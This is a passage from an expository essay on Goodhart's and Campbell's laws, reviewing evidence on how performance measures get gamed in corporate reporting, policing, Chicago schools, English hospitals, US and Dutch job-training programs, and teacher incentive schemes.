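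The best evidence that managers give up long-run value to meet near-term numbers comes from past increases in how often US companies reported their results. The SEC required reports every six months from 1955 and every quarter from 1970, and some companies had changed earlier by choice or under stock exchange rules. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), by Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam, compared companies that began reporting more often with others that did not, and found that more frequent reporting was followed by a large drop in investment. This evidence is direct, but it comes from a period before companies held earnings calls or investors followed results online.

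A more recent study had a different result. The United Kingdom stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, and Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal found no statistically significant rise in investment afterward, according to *SEC's Semiannual Reporting Proposal*, a review of the research by the consultancy Stout. But fewer than 10 percent of companies stopped reporting quarterly, so the study mainly shows the effect of lifting the requirement when most companies keep reporting quarterly.

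American companies might keep announcing earnings every quarter even if the SEC made quarterly filings optional. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), in which accounting researchers support that change, cites a study by Li and Ramesh of more than 240,000 SEC filings. About 80 percent of the quarterly filings came after the company had announced its earnings, and share prices barely reacted to them because investors had already responded to the announcement. If companies kept making these announcements, which the new rule would allow, managers would still face pressure to meet quarterly forecasts.

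By August 8, 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the proposal, according to a count by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach reported in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Comment letters come from people who care enough to write, so they show how unpopular the idea is but provide little evidence of its effects. The Council of Institutional Investors objects in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) that fewer reports would make it harder to spot trends in a company's performance. FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that promotes long-term investment, supports the proposal as a step toward reducing short-termism.

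Stein's model suggests that the benefit would be modest even if companies did switch from quarterly to half-yearly results. A project that costs money in one quarter and earns it back in the next would no longer lower reported earnings. Research that takes five years to pay off would still lower earnings in every report until then, and investors might give each report more weight because there would be fewer.

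## What happens to a measure once decisions depend on it?

Managers distort earnings because investors act on them. Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, thought much the same would happen to almost any number governments acted on. He argued this in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted in *Evaluation and Program Planning*, 1979), a paper on how to find out whether public programs work.

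Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will face "corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." He called these two laws. The first is that the indicator becomes a worse guide to what is happening, and the second is that the work it measures gets worse.

Inaccurate records and worse service don't always occur together. English ambulance staff who "corrected" their response times made the record inaccurate, but no patient waited longer as a result. The eye hospital that cancelled follow-up appointments had accurate waiting times for new patients but gave worse care.

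### Campbell's examples

Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. He began with Chicago, where the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. People still trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had always tried to corrupt them, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census to make decisions.

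His fullest example is the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that police solve. Suppose a department receives 100 burglary complaints and solves 20 of them. If officers don't record 20 of the unsolved complaints, the rate rises from 20 to 25 percent, and this is hard to check because no one else has a record of them. If officers record every complaint but persuade one arrested burglar to confess to ten of the unsolved burglaries, the rate rises to 30 percent. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved crimes, and believed many of them confessed to crimes they had not committed. Unlike the missing complaints, false confessions corrupt the justice system as well as the indicator.

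In Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value when the scores became the aim.

Weight, item count and monetary value were useful summaries of a Soviet factory's output until planners made them official goals. Factories judged by weight then made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, while those judged by item count made their smallest. Factories judged by monetary value kept to one product to avoid the delay of retooling.

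The US Army's body count in Vietnam was introduced as a reform, to replace unbelievably large estimates of enemy casualties with a count of the bodies left on the battlefield, which officials expected to be lower and easier to verify. Commanders then used the count to judge individual battalions, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself. In a guerrilla war, it was also often unclear who was an enemy. Campbell blamed the pressure to produce bodies for Lieutenant William Calley's part in the massacre of civilians at My Lai. He gave no evidence about Calley's motives, so the example supports his account of the statistic much better than his account of the massacre.

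### Why Campbell still wanted to measure

Campbell still wanted far more evaluation of public programs, but saw corruption of the measures as one of the main problems to solve first. He suggested studying how people had uncovered such corruption and building those safeguards into future programs. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator had exposed the teaching of test answers, and in a later experiment in Seattle, the teachers' union watched for abuses.

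He also recommended studying indicators that seemed relatively immune, and named the census and the cost-of-living index. The census is a weak example, since he had just said it was honest because few decisions depended on it. The cost-of-living index is a better one because it was already regularly used in political decisions.

Campbell thought that using several imperfect indicators would help, though he noted that an earlier critic of performance measures, V. F. Ridgway, doubted this. He also wanted evaluators to collect the opinions of staff, clients and neighbors and, if these contradicted the numbers, to distrust the numbers until they understood why. He argued that evaluators should judge programs and never the people who run them, partly because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation. Principal-agent theory mostly starts from the opposite aim of using the measure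 to motivate a particular person.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made a similar observation about monetary policy. In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money. That quantity can be defined in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had had the most stable relationship with national income. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets.

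At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." He meant it as a humorous aside, and it rested on limited observation. The wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that Campbell's law arguably came first. Campbell presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974.

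Some of the breakdown had other causes, such as the oil shock of 1973. Countries may also have chosen a measure after a lucky run, like the companies that adopted Economic Value Added. The end of such a run should only bring the chosen measure back to the level of the others, but Goodhart thought it had done worse.

In *Competition and Credit Control* (2014), Goodhart explains how British banks could get around one type of control on lending. The authorities hoped to limit lending by making banks hold a certain ratio of liquid assets, which can quickly be turned into cash. Short-term bills issued by private companies counted toward this ratio, so a bank that was short of liquid assets could adjust its interest rates to get customers to borrow by issuing bills instead of taking ordinary loans. The bank could improve its ratio this way without any reduction in lending and without falsifying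 anything.

Goodhart connects his law to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behavior when the government changes its policy, so relationships observed under the old policy may not hold under the new one. This mechanism is broader than Campbell's, which involves people who help to produce the number used to judge them. Most of the people whose decisions determine the quantity of money do not know or care what the target is, and nobody judges them by it. Goodhart's law also has no counterpart to Campbell's second claim, since a relationship can stop being useful for prediction without the economy getting worse.

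Goodhart adds that authorities who set a target also have a reason to claim success. They may change their own behavior to meet it or ignore signs that those they regulate are manipulating the result.

### What the multitask model leaves out

Many of Campbell's examples are cases of effort substitution. When an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff rushed interviews and placed people badly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains this well, but it assumes that the measure always equals the measured effort plus random error, however large the bonus. A larger bonus for features makes the feature count a worse guide to the software's value, but the count stays accurate. Campbell's clerks and police officers could also change the record.

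Economists can add falsification to the model as an extra task, as Holmström did for Wells Fargo. This explains why someone would falsify a number, but whether they can depends on who keeps the records and who checks them. Changes in classification are harder to fit into the model, because the true number may depend on someone's judgment. Campbell cites studies finding that, during President Nixon's crackdown on crime, police recorded some offenses as less serious ones, though some of those offenses may have been borderline.

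The model also assumes that the principal wants the final outcome, but in practice the principal may need a good number to show superiors. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a study of cheating by educators on standardized tests, finds that large scandals tend to arise when school and district leaders organize the cheating. Theories about individual teachers do not explain these cases well.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

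The agent in the multitask model always knows the difference between the measure and the goal. If the maintainer writes features for a bonus, she knows she is neglecting the code. Over time, though, she might come to think that a high feature count is good work. Accounting researchers call this surrogation, which means acting as though a measure were the thing it represents. The contractors in Texarkana similarly argued in their defense that their agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that one test.

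*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on whether pay encourages surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the goal. For example, managers at a company that wants satisfied customers might start to treat a survey score as the goal. Both experiments supported the prediction that managers do this more often when their pay depends on one measure than when it depends on several measures of the same goal. One likely reason is that several measures sometimes give conflicting results, which reminds people that none of them is the goal.

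Later experiments found other influences on surrogation. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* that managers surrogated less if they had helped choose the strategy. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that a more flexible measurement system also reduced surrogation, but only when business conditions were changing quickly and money spent on one investment was unavailable for another. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, people who took longer to respond and showed more brain activity surrogated less, as one would expect if surrogation is a mental shortcut.

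These experiments are good evidence that people make this mistake, but they do not show how much damage it does in real organizations. The mistake matters for choosing a remedy because removing a bonus removes the reason for deliberate gaming, but someone who sincerely believes that the number is the goal may keep pursuing it.

### Teachers who changed answers in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) measured one kind of corruption, cheating by school staff, in Chicago's public schools. Pupils there took a multiple-choice exam each year, and staff handled the answer sheets before sending them off for scoring. The researchers had every answer given by pupils in grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000, and looked for two signs that a teacher or administrator had cheated.

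The first sign was a large jump in a class's scores that disappeared the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 and calculated

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

If a class ranks at 0.95 one year and its pupils rank at 0.10 the next, it scores about 1.71. If a good teacher's class also ranks at 0.95, but its pupils keep what they learned and so make average progress the next year, it scores only 1.15.

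The second sign was an unlikely pattern of answers. For example, many pupils might give identical answers to a run of consecutive questions, or miss easy questions and get hard ones right.

Suspicious answers and large temporary jumps in scores can each occur without cheating. The two were only weakly related across most classrooms, but large temporary jumps were much more common in the classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating and estimated that cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method caught fewer than 60 percent of cases when they simulated a teacher correcting six answers for half the class. It wrongly flagged only 2 percent of simulated good teachers whose pupils made equally large gains.

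Cheating also increased when more depended on the scores. From 1996 the district put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils in some grades who scored too low. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points, and the policy of holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65. These were large increases compared with the average rate of 1.1 percent. Classrooms one standard deviation above average, whose schools were unlikely to face probation, showed no significant change.

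Cheating also depended on opportunity. It was 65 percent less likely in classrooms with pupils from more than one grade, where anyone cheating would have had to deal with two different exams.

In spring 2002 the district let the researchers retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the exam, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows how much pupils had gained since the previous spring, in the exam's standard score units.

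| Classrooms | Reading gain, original exam | Reading gain, retest | Math gain, original exam | Math gain, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the district | 14.3 | – | 16.9 | – |
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspected of cheating to hide poor teaching | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The teachers most likely to have cheated had reported gains nearly twice the district average, but their pupils had actually made roughly average progress. Pupils in the next group had learned only about half as much as usual in a year, though the original scores did not show this. Good teachers' classes kept nearly all their gains, and randomly chosen classrooms kept most of theirs, 12.2 points out of 14.5 across the two subjects.

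The scores had lost much of their meaning in some classrooms but little in others. The retest could detect altered answers but not narrow coaching, because pupils drilled for this type of exam would do well on the retest too.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

The English waiting-time targets led to gaming, but patients also waited less. Besides the cancelled eye appointments and the trolleys classed as beds, Bevan and Hood describe a target that emergency patients should spend no more than four hours in the department, which led to some patients waiting in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them in time. The nine hospital trusts that improperly adjusted their waiting lists altered nearly 6,000 patients' records.

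Bevan and Hood also cite figures from the National Audit Office. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3 percent did, even though more people came. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the improvement was real, because they come from hospitals that had a reason to game them.

Comparison with another country gives a better test. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) used policy differences between the countries of the United Kingdom and found that the English targets shortened waits for planned treatment without apparent harm to other aspects of care. *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) looked for harmful side effects of the four-hour target and found none, even though waiting times had improved dramatically.

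These findings are compatible with the harm at the eye hospital. Researchers can look for side effects only where they have data, and national averages can improve while one hospital harms its patients.

The targets probably worked as well as they did because a short wait is part of what patients want. In Baker's terms, the angle between the measure and the goal was small, meaning that many ways of improving the measure also helped patients, whereas few ways of raising a body count help to win a war.

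### When the law holds

A target can corrupt a measure only if it affects someone's decisions. Sterling M3, a measure of the British money supply, had misled policymakers when it was used as a target. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) joked that it would become reliable again because its new target was too ludicrous for anyone to heed.

The people under pressure must also be able to change the number, by altering the record or their own behavior. Police officers can leave a complaint unrecorded, but a shopkeeper has little effect on a national price index, and the officials who compile it do not set the prices. Campbell's law therefore fits best where people record their own results, face large rewards or penalties, and are unlikely to be caught.

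Even then, a relationship may shift predictably instead of collapsing. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who manipulate the information that a formula uses to score them. Suppose each point of some characteristic adds *b* to a loan applicant's score, and faking *a* points costs her ½*ca*². She fakes *b*/*c* points, which raises her score by *b*²/*c*. If *b* is 2 and *c* is 4, she fakes half a point and her score rises by 1.

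If all applicants find faking equally hard and the lender knows how hard, the lender can subtract 1 from every score and predict as well as before. As in signal jamming, applicants still each spend 0.5 on faking, because the lender would subtract 1 even from someone who stopped. If faking is easier for some applicants than others and the lender cannot tell which, no single correction works.

Choosing the highest scorers can go wrong even when nobody games the measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a score as the true value plus an error and describes three cases, which depend on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme true values. If extreme true values are more common, choosing higher scorers continues to bring better results. As extreme errors become more common, choosing ever higher scorers eventually brings no benefit and can even do harm.

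Earlier work had assumed that a measure's error is unrelated to the true value. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption and found that the type of result stays the same when extreme true values and extreme errors are both rare. They also constructed an example with rare extreme values and common extreme errors, in which raising the score too far is counterproductive.

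Campbell wrote that the more people use a measure to make decisions, the more corrupted it becomes, but he never said by how much. There is probably no general figure, because the effect depends on how strong the incentive is, how easily people can change the number, and how closely the number matches the goal. When Chicago's school district introduced the same policies everywhere, suspected cheating rose sharply in the weakest classrooms but did not change significantly in the strongest.

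## What did later results show about job-training centers and teachers judged early?

Chicago's retests came a few weeks after the exam, too soon to show how the pupils fared as adults. Organizations seldom compare an interim measure, years later, with the outcome it stood in for. The US program under the Job Training Partnership Act is the best-documented exception, because the government ran a randomized experiment there while training centers were earning rewards for early results. Researchers have since made similar comparisons for teachers, with more varied results.

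### How training centers timed their results

A training center that scored well could add as much as 20 to 30 percent to its regular budget, according to Heckman and colleagues, and could spend the award more freely than its other money. The main measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the center closed their case.

The rule that gave centers up to 90 days to close a case was a response to gaming. Under the previous federal program, centers could keep cases open indefinitely. The Department of Labor found that some kept them open for two or three years after last seeing the trainee. Courty and Marschke describe the 90-day limit as a compromise. Job training has no natural end, so caseworkers needed some freedom to decide when a trainee was finished, but without a limit they would never record a failure.

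Even with the limit, centers closed employed trainees' cases at once and held the others open. Waiting to close an employed trainee's case was risky because the trainee might lose the job. About a quarter of trainees employed when their cases closed no longer held the same job three months later. The reported rate therefore included jobs that some trainees found during the 90 days but did not subtract jobs that others lost.

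Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, measured the effect of this timing. According to the 2011 book edited by Heckman and colleagues, centers reported that 58.3 percent of trainees had jobs. The rate would have been 47.0 percent, or about 20 percent lower, if the centers had closed every case on the last day of training.

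Waiting also left centers with unemployed trainees in June, when the program year ended. Each center then had to choose how many of them to record as failures that year and how many to carry into the next. For example, a center with a 64 percent standard might have already closed 100 cases and have 15 unemployed trainees left.

| Employed among the 100 closed cases | Extra cases the center closes in June | Final employment rate | Award this year |
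|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15 | 65.2% | Yes |
| 70 | 9 | 64.2% | Yes |
| 60 | 15 | 52.2% | No |

A center with 75 successes can record all 15 failures and still win. With 70 successes, it can record only nine, so it holds the other six over to the next year. With 60, it has already lost, so it may as well record all 15 and start the next year without them. The centers' actual records fit this pattern.

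Courty and Marschke found signs that managing the timing of cases used up resources. The centers that timed their cases most aggressively produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Centers were also more likely to cut training short in June, and people who trained in June gained less. The researchers infer that managing the caseload took staff time away from training.

A badly run center might both watch its numbers closely and train people poorly, which could also explain the difference between centers. The June pattern is harder to explain this way because it depends on the time of year, but people who train in June may differ from other trainees.

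### Moving the measurement date

In 1990 the Department of Labor began to replace the exit measures. Investigations by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs, had suggested that centers favored quick job placements over training with lasting benefits. The new measures covered trainees' employment and earnings in the three months after they left.

Courty and Marschke surveyed center managers by telephone in early 1994 to find out what had changed. Managers at eleven centers answered the relevant questions, and those at nine said caseworkers now kept track of trainees until the follow-up date. Staff at one center called each trainee in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 to check whether she was ready for the follow-up survey. Other centers provided childcare or clothing allowances, and some pressed employers to keep a trainee on until the third month. All the administrators said they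 offered no more counseling or help finding work after the follow-up date and did not contact the trainee again.

The survey was small, and most managers answered from memory. Some of the help was probably valuable, since a parent with childcare may keep a job long enough to become good at it. But nothing about a new job makes it secure after exactly 13 weeks, so the centers must have stopped helping then because of the measure.

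The Department also dropped a cost measure, which divided a center's spending by the number of trainees who left with jobs. Officials believed it discouraged longer courses. Marschke later studied both changes, and the book by Heckman and colleagues describes his results as mixed. The three-month measures seemed to encourage training that raised long-term earnings. Without the cost measure, however, centers offered more classroom vocational courses, which were the longest and most expensive of the main types of training and produced the smallest earnings gains. The cost measure had apparently discouraged courses that did little to raise earnings, even though it looked more short-sighted than the three-month measures.

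### Did the early measures predict who gained from training?

Researchers at 16 centers randomly assigned accepted applicants either to the program or to a control group that could not enter it for 18 months. They surveyed both groups about work and earnings over the 18 months after assignment, and some people again at 30 months. The average difference between the groups is the gain from access to the program. The researchers adjusted this figure because many people assigned to the program never enrolled.

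Even with an experiment, researchers cannot measure how much training helped any one person. In 2002, Heckman and colleagues therefore compared subgroups, using 43 overlapping subgroups of men and 43 of women, defined by characteristics such as race, age, education, recent employment and training center. For each subgroup, they estimated the average gain from training and calculated the average score on each early measure. If the measures worked, subgroups with high scores would also have large gains.

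The table shows how well each measure predicted gains in earnings. The percentage is the R², the share of the variation in gains between subgroups that the measure accounts for. The sign shows whether higher scores went with larger or smaller gains.

| Early measure | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at exit | − 8.1% | − 4.3% | + 3.3% | − 1.7% |
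| Employment at exit | − 0.04% | − 0.7% | + 7.8% | + 1.0% |
| Weekly earnings after three months | − 0.4% | − 0.3% | + 2.0% | − 1.0% |
| Employment after three months | + 2.5% | − 0.2% | + 2.6% | + 8.1% |

Heckman and colleagues ran the same regressions for gains in employment, for a total of 32. The highest R² was 12.5 percent, and that relationship had the wrong sign, since women's subgroups with higher wages at exit had smaller gains in employment. Of the 32 relationships, 20 were negative, including 15 of the 16 for women. For women's subgroups, each extra dollar in hourly wage at exit was associated with an 18-month earnings gain that was about $578 smaller.

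Only one of the 32 relationships is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce one or two. The negative signs are therefore weak evidence of a true negative relationship. The results suggest that the early measures had almost no correlation with later gains.

The low R² values also need careful interpretation, because the gains were hard to estimate. Women who were out of the labor force when they applied gained about $1,544 over 18 months, but the standard error was about $600. Even an ideal measure could not have predicted the random error in such estimates. Men's employment after three months gave the most encouraging result. A subgroup with an employment rate ten percentage points higher gained about $1,900 more over 30 months, but this result was just short of statistical significance, and the relationship was negative for women.

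As the 2011 book notes, the analysis cannot show whether the awards made staff work harder. It tests only whether the measures would lead centers to the people who gain most from training. If harder work raised every trainee's gain by $100, the relationship between scores and gains would look exactly the same.

Most other studies had similar results. In one, Burghardt and Schochet compared whole centers instead of subgroups, using an experiment in the Job Corps, a federal training program for young people. They found no systematic difference in gains between centers with consistently high ratings and those with low ones. The clearest exception was a program that trained welfare recipients as home health aides, where early employment and earnings did predict later gains. Its trainees were similar to one another and all prepared for the same occupation. Heckman and colleagues suggest that the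 program also led few people into further education, which lowers earnings at first and raises them later.

### Measuring early and measuring the wrong thing

The exit measures had two separate faults. They were taken early, and they counted how many trainees had jobs rather than how much the program had increased that number.

Suppose one applicant would work 80 percent of the time without training and 82 percent with it. Another would work 30 percent of the time without training and 45 percent with it. Training helps the second applicant far more, but a center judged on employment would rather admit the first. Measuring their employment ten years later would not remove that preference if the same gaps remained.

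Measuring gains would not solve the timing problem either. If a course inspires a trainee to go to college, she will probably earn less in the next year than she would have without the course. A comparison with a control group after three months would show a loss. Early gains can also overstate the lasting effect, as they did in the Riverside welfare-to-work trial.

For the job-training program, the evidence suggests that the larger problem was counting jobs instead of gains. The exit measures predicted gains poorly even over 18 months, a period that often included the exit date. Moving the measurement date also did little to help. In 10 of the 16 possible comparisons, the three-month measure explained less of the variation in gains than the corresponding exit measure.

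In an older study of federal training programs, Gay and Borus found that changes in wages and weeks worked from before a program to just after it predicted later gains much better than employment just after the program did. But no measure was reliable across all the programs and groups they studied.

The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced the job-training program in 2000, added a before-and-after measure of earnings and extended the follow-up to six months. But people often enter training after losing a job or having a bad few months, a drop in earnings that economists call the "Ashenfelter dip", and their earnings would have recovered anyway. If someone who normally earns $1,500 a month enters training when she is earning $300 and then returns to $1,500, the measure counts a gain of $1,200 a month for the center, even if the training had no effect.

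### Did it matter if centers picked easy cases?

A job-training center judged on employment has a reason to enroll people who would find work without its help. Heckman and colleagues found that this practice, which critics called cream skimming, probably wasted little of the program's money, though the critics had expected it to waste a lot.

In one test, they compared the distributions of earnings in the treatment and control groups, assuming that training does not change people's rank, so that a woman in the middle of one group would also be in the middle of the other. On that assumption, women between the 20th and 90th percentiles gained roughly $800 over 18 months. Those below the 20th percentile had no earnings with or without the program, and those in the top tenth gained somewhat more. A center that chose a woman at the 80th percentile over one at the 40th therefore gave up almost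 nothing in total earnings gains.

This result is closely related to the failure of the measures. If employment and wages barely predict who will gain from training, a center that selects people with good job prospects will get about the same average gain as one that selects at random. Cream skimming can still be unfair, since the law required centers to serve those "most in need" as well as those who could benefit. The assumption about ranks is also strong, and the estimates for particular groups are too imprecise to rule out larger losses.

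Not all centers selected the easy cases. Heckman, Smith and Taber found that caseworkers at the center in Corpus Christi, Texas, favored applicants with low expected earnings, even though this made the center's results look worse. The caseworkers showed only a weak tendency to choose people who would gain more. A likely reason is that awards went into the center's budget and could not be paid to staff as bonuses, so caseworkers who wanted to help the poorest applicants lost little by doing so.

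Other centers responded more to the measures. The center in Cook County, Illinois, wrote performance targets into its contracts with training providers. These targets were much higher than those the state had set for the center, which protected the center if some providers fell short.

### Paying only for jobs in the Netherlands

The Dutch government used much stronger incentives. It hired private companies to help people on unemployment or disability benefits find work. At first it typically paid about half the fee up front and the rest when a client found a job. Starting in 2003, it switched many contracts to paying only if the client found a job.

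Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, studied records of about 244,000 clients assigned to these companies between 2002 and 2005. They compared changes over time between types of clients whose contracts moved to the new system and types whose contracts did not. This removes the effect of fixed differences between the types. However, the government chose to change the contracts of clients with better job prospects, and those clients' chances of work might have been changing for other reasons.

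| Clients | Change in all placements (percentage points) | Jobs of 6 to 12 months | Jobs of more than 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |
| Unemployed | +2.8 | +2.3 | +0.5 |
| Disabled | +1.2 | +3.3 | −2.1 |

Across all clients, the new contracts raised the job placement rate by 2.1 percentage points, compared with an average rate of about 34 percent. The whole increase was in jobs with contracts of a year or less. The small fall in longer jobs could easily be chance, and the larger fall among disabled clients is only marginally significant. The data end when clients leave the program, so they cannot show whether the short jobs led to permanent ones.

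The side effects appeared mostly among disabled clients, who were expensive to help and less likely to find work. Companies sent back slightly more of them before the program started. Those who found jobs did so nearly a fifth faster than before. Koning and Heinrich take this as a sign of "parking", in which a company concentrates on its most employable clients and does the minimum for the rest. This evidence is indirect because they did not observe how much help each client received.

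Koning and Heinrich cite similar behavior in schools. When Chicago judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a set standard, pupils far below or far above it got less attention than those close to it.

### Teachers who raise test scores

Schools usually judge teachers on pupils' progress, which avoids much of the problem with counting jobs. A teacher's value-added is the difference between her pupils' scores and the scores predicted from their earlier results and backgrounds. If her pupils were predicted to average 60 and they average 64, her value-added is 4 points. This is still an early measure, because parents and taxpayers care about what pupils can do as adults.

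In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2014), Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff tested how well a teacher's value-added predicts pupils' adult outcomes. They linked the school records of more than one million children in a large American city to later tax records. Pupils who spent one year between grades four and eight with a teacher whose value-added was one standard deviation above average earned about 1.3 percent more at age 28 and were 0.8 percentage points more likely to go to college. The effect on test scores mostly faded within a few years, so an evaluator who checked scores again in high school would have thought the benefit had largely disappeared.

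The researchers checked their results by looking at teachers who moved between schools or grades. When a teacher with high value-added arrived, the next group of pupils did better than the last, as expected. These moves provided enough data to estimate effects on college attendance but not on earnings, so the earnings result depends more on adjusting for differences between pupils.

Jesse Rothstein used data from North Carolina to challenge the method in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers: Comment* (2017). He found that arriving teachers with high value-added tended to get pupils who had done better the year before, and that the estimated long-run effects depended on how he adjusted for this. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff replied that the pattern came largely from calculating value-added from overlapping data. The dispute is mainly over how large the long-run effects are, and most later studies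 have found that teachers have some.

For most of the period that Chetty and his colleagues studied, the district did not use value-added to judge individual teachers, so a high score usually reflected how a teacher taught without that pressure. The researchers still left out the top 1 percent of teachers by value-added, because their pupils' scores tended to jump and then drop, a pattern Jacob and Levitt had linked to cheating. Chetty and his colleagues warned that value-added might become a worse guide to teaching once schools rewarded it.

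### Professors whose students did worse later

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Scott Carrell and James West found a very different pattern among professors. They studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in required courses. Everyone in a course takes the same exam, and students then take required advanced courses. Carrell and West could therefore measure a professor's effect on students' results in both the introductory course and later ones.

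Students whose introductory calculus professors got the best exam results tended to do worse in later mathematics and engineering courses. Less experienced professors got better results in their own course than more experienced ones, but did less for students' later results. Students gave better evaluations to professors who raised their grades in the introductory course.

The effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average at raising exam results improved them by about 0.05 standard deviations. One possible explanation is that less experienced professors kept closely to the exam material, while others taught a broader understanding of the subject. Another is that students who found the first course hard learned to study harder. Either way, the exam results would have misled a dean who wanted to know which professors prepared students best.

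The Academy paid no bonus for exam results, so a bonus cannot explain the pattern. Career concerns might explain it, since universities often use student evaluations in promotion decisions, and professors who teach to the exam get better evaluations. But the professors may just have had different teaching styles, in which case the exam results were misleading without any gaming, as surrogate measures in medicine can be.

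In *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (2014), Michela Braga, Marco Paccagnella and Michele Pellizzari report a similar result from Bocconi University in Italy, where students were also randomly assigned to teachers. The teachers who did most to improve students' results in later courses tended to receive worse evaluations.

### Paying Kenyan teachers for exam results

In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer tested the effect of rewarding teachers for exam scores in 100 primary schools in rural western Kenya, where teachers were absent about a fifth of the time. For two years, a nonprofit offered teachers in 50 randomly chosen schools prizes worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary if their school did well on district exams. To stop schools from keeping weak pupils away, the program gave a low score to any pupil who missed the exam.

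Scores on the exams that counted for prizes rose, but scores on other exams did not. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions, but they did not come to school more often or assign more homework than before. The share of pupils who took the exam increased, but the dropout rate did not fall. After the program ended, pupils in the prize schools did no better than those in other schools.

Because the schools were chosen at random, the prizes must have caused the rise in scores. An official who saw only the district exams would have called the program a success. But the prizes were fairly small, and some teachers may have thought it unwise to change how they taught for a two-year program.

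### Why the results differ

Different incentives can explain why the American and Kenyan results differ. Few of the American teachers had a reason to raise scores for their own sake, so the ones with high value-added seem to have been better teachers. The Kenyan teachers did have a reason, and the easiest way to raise scores was to coach pupils for a particular exam. The feature count became misleading in the same way once the programmers' employer paid a bonus for it.

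But a measure can keep its value even when people are rewarded for it. Victor Lavy's *Teachers' Pay for Performance in the Long-Run* (2020) follows up an experiment in Israel in which high school teachers competed for bonuses based on their pupils' final exams. It reports that about a decade and a half later, the pupils had completed more university education and earned more than others. Pupils in Israel generally need to pass these exams to enter university, so a pupil who passed because of extra coaching gained something useful even if she soon forgot the material. The Kenyan district exams gave most of the pupils who took them no such opportunity.

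In the 1990s Texas rated high schools partly on the share of pupils who passed state exams. David Deming and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), found that the later effects on pupils depended on which rating their school was close to. In schools at risk of the lowest rating, scores rose, and pupils were later more likely to finish college and earned more at 25. In schools close to earning a higher rating, there was no overall benefit, and low-scoring pupils went on to get less education and earn less. These schools had classified more of their low-scoring pupils as needing special education, so that their scores would not count toward the rating.

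Both kinds of school had the same exams and rating system, but the easiest way to improve differed. A school with many failing pupils could not exempt them all and had to teach them, while a school only slightly short of a better rating could reach it by removing a few pupils from the count.

### Looking beyond test scores

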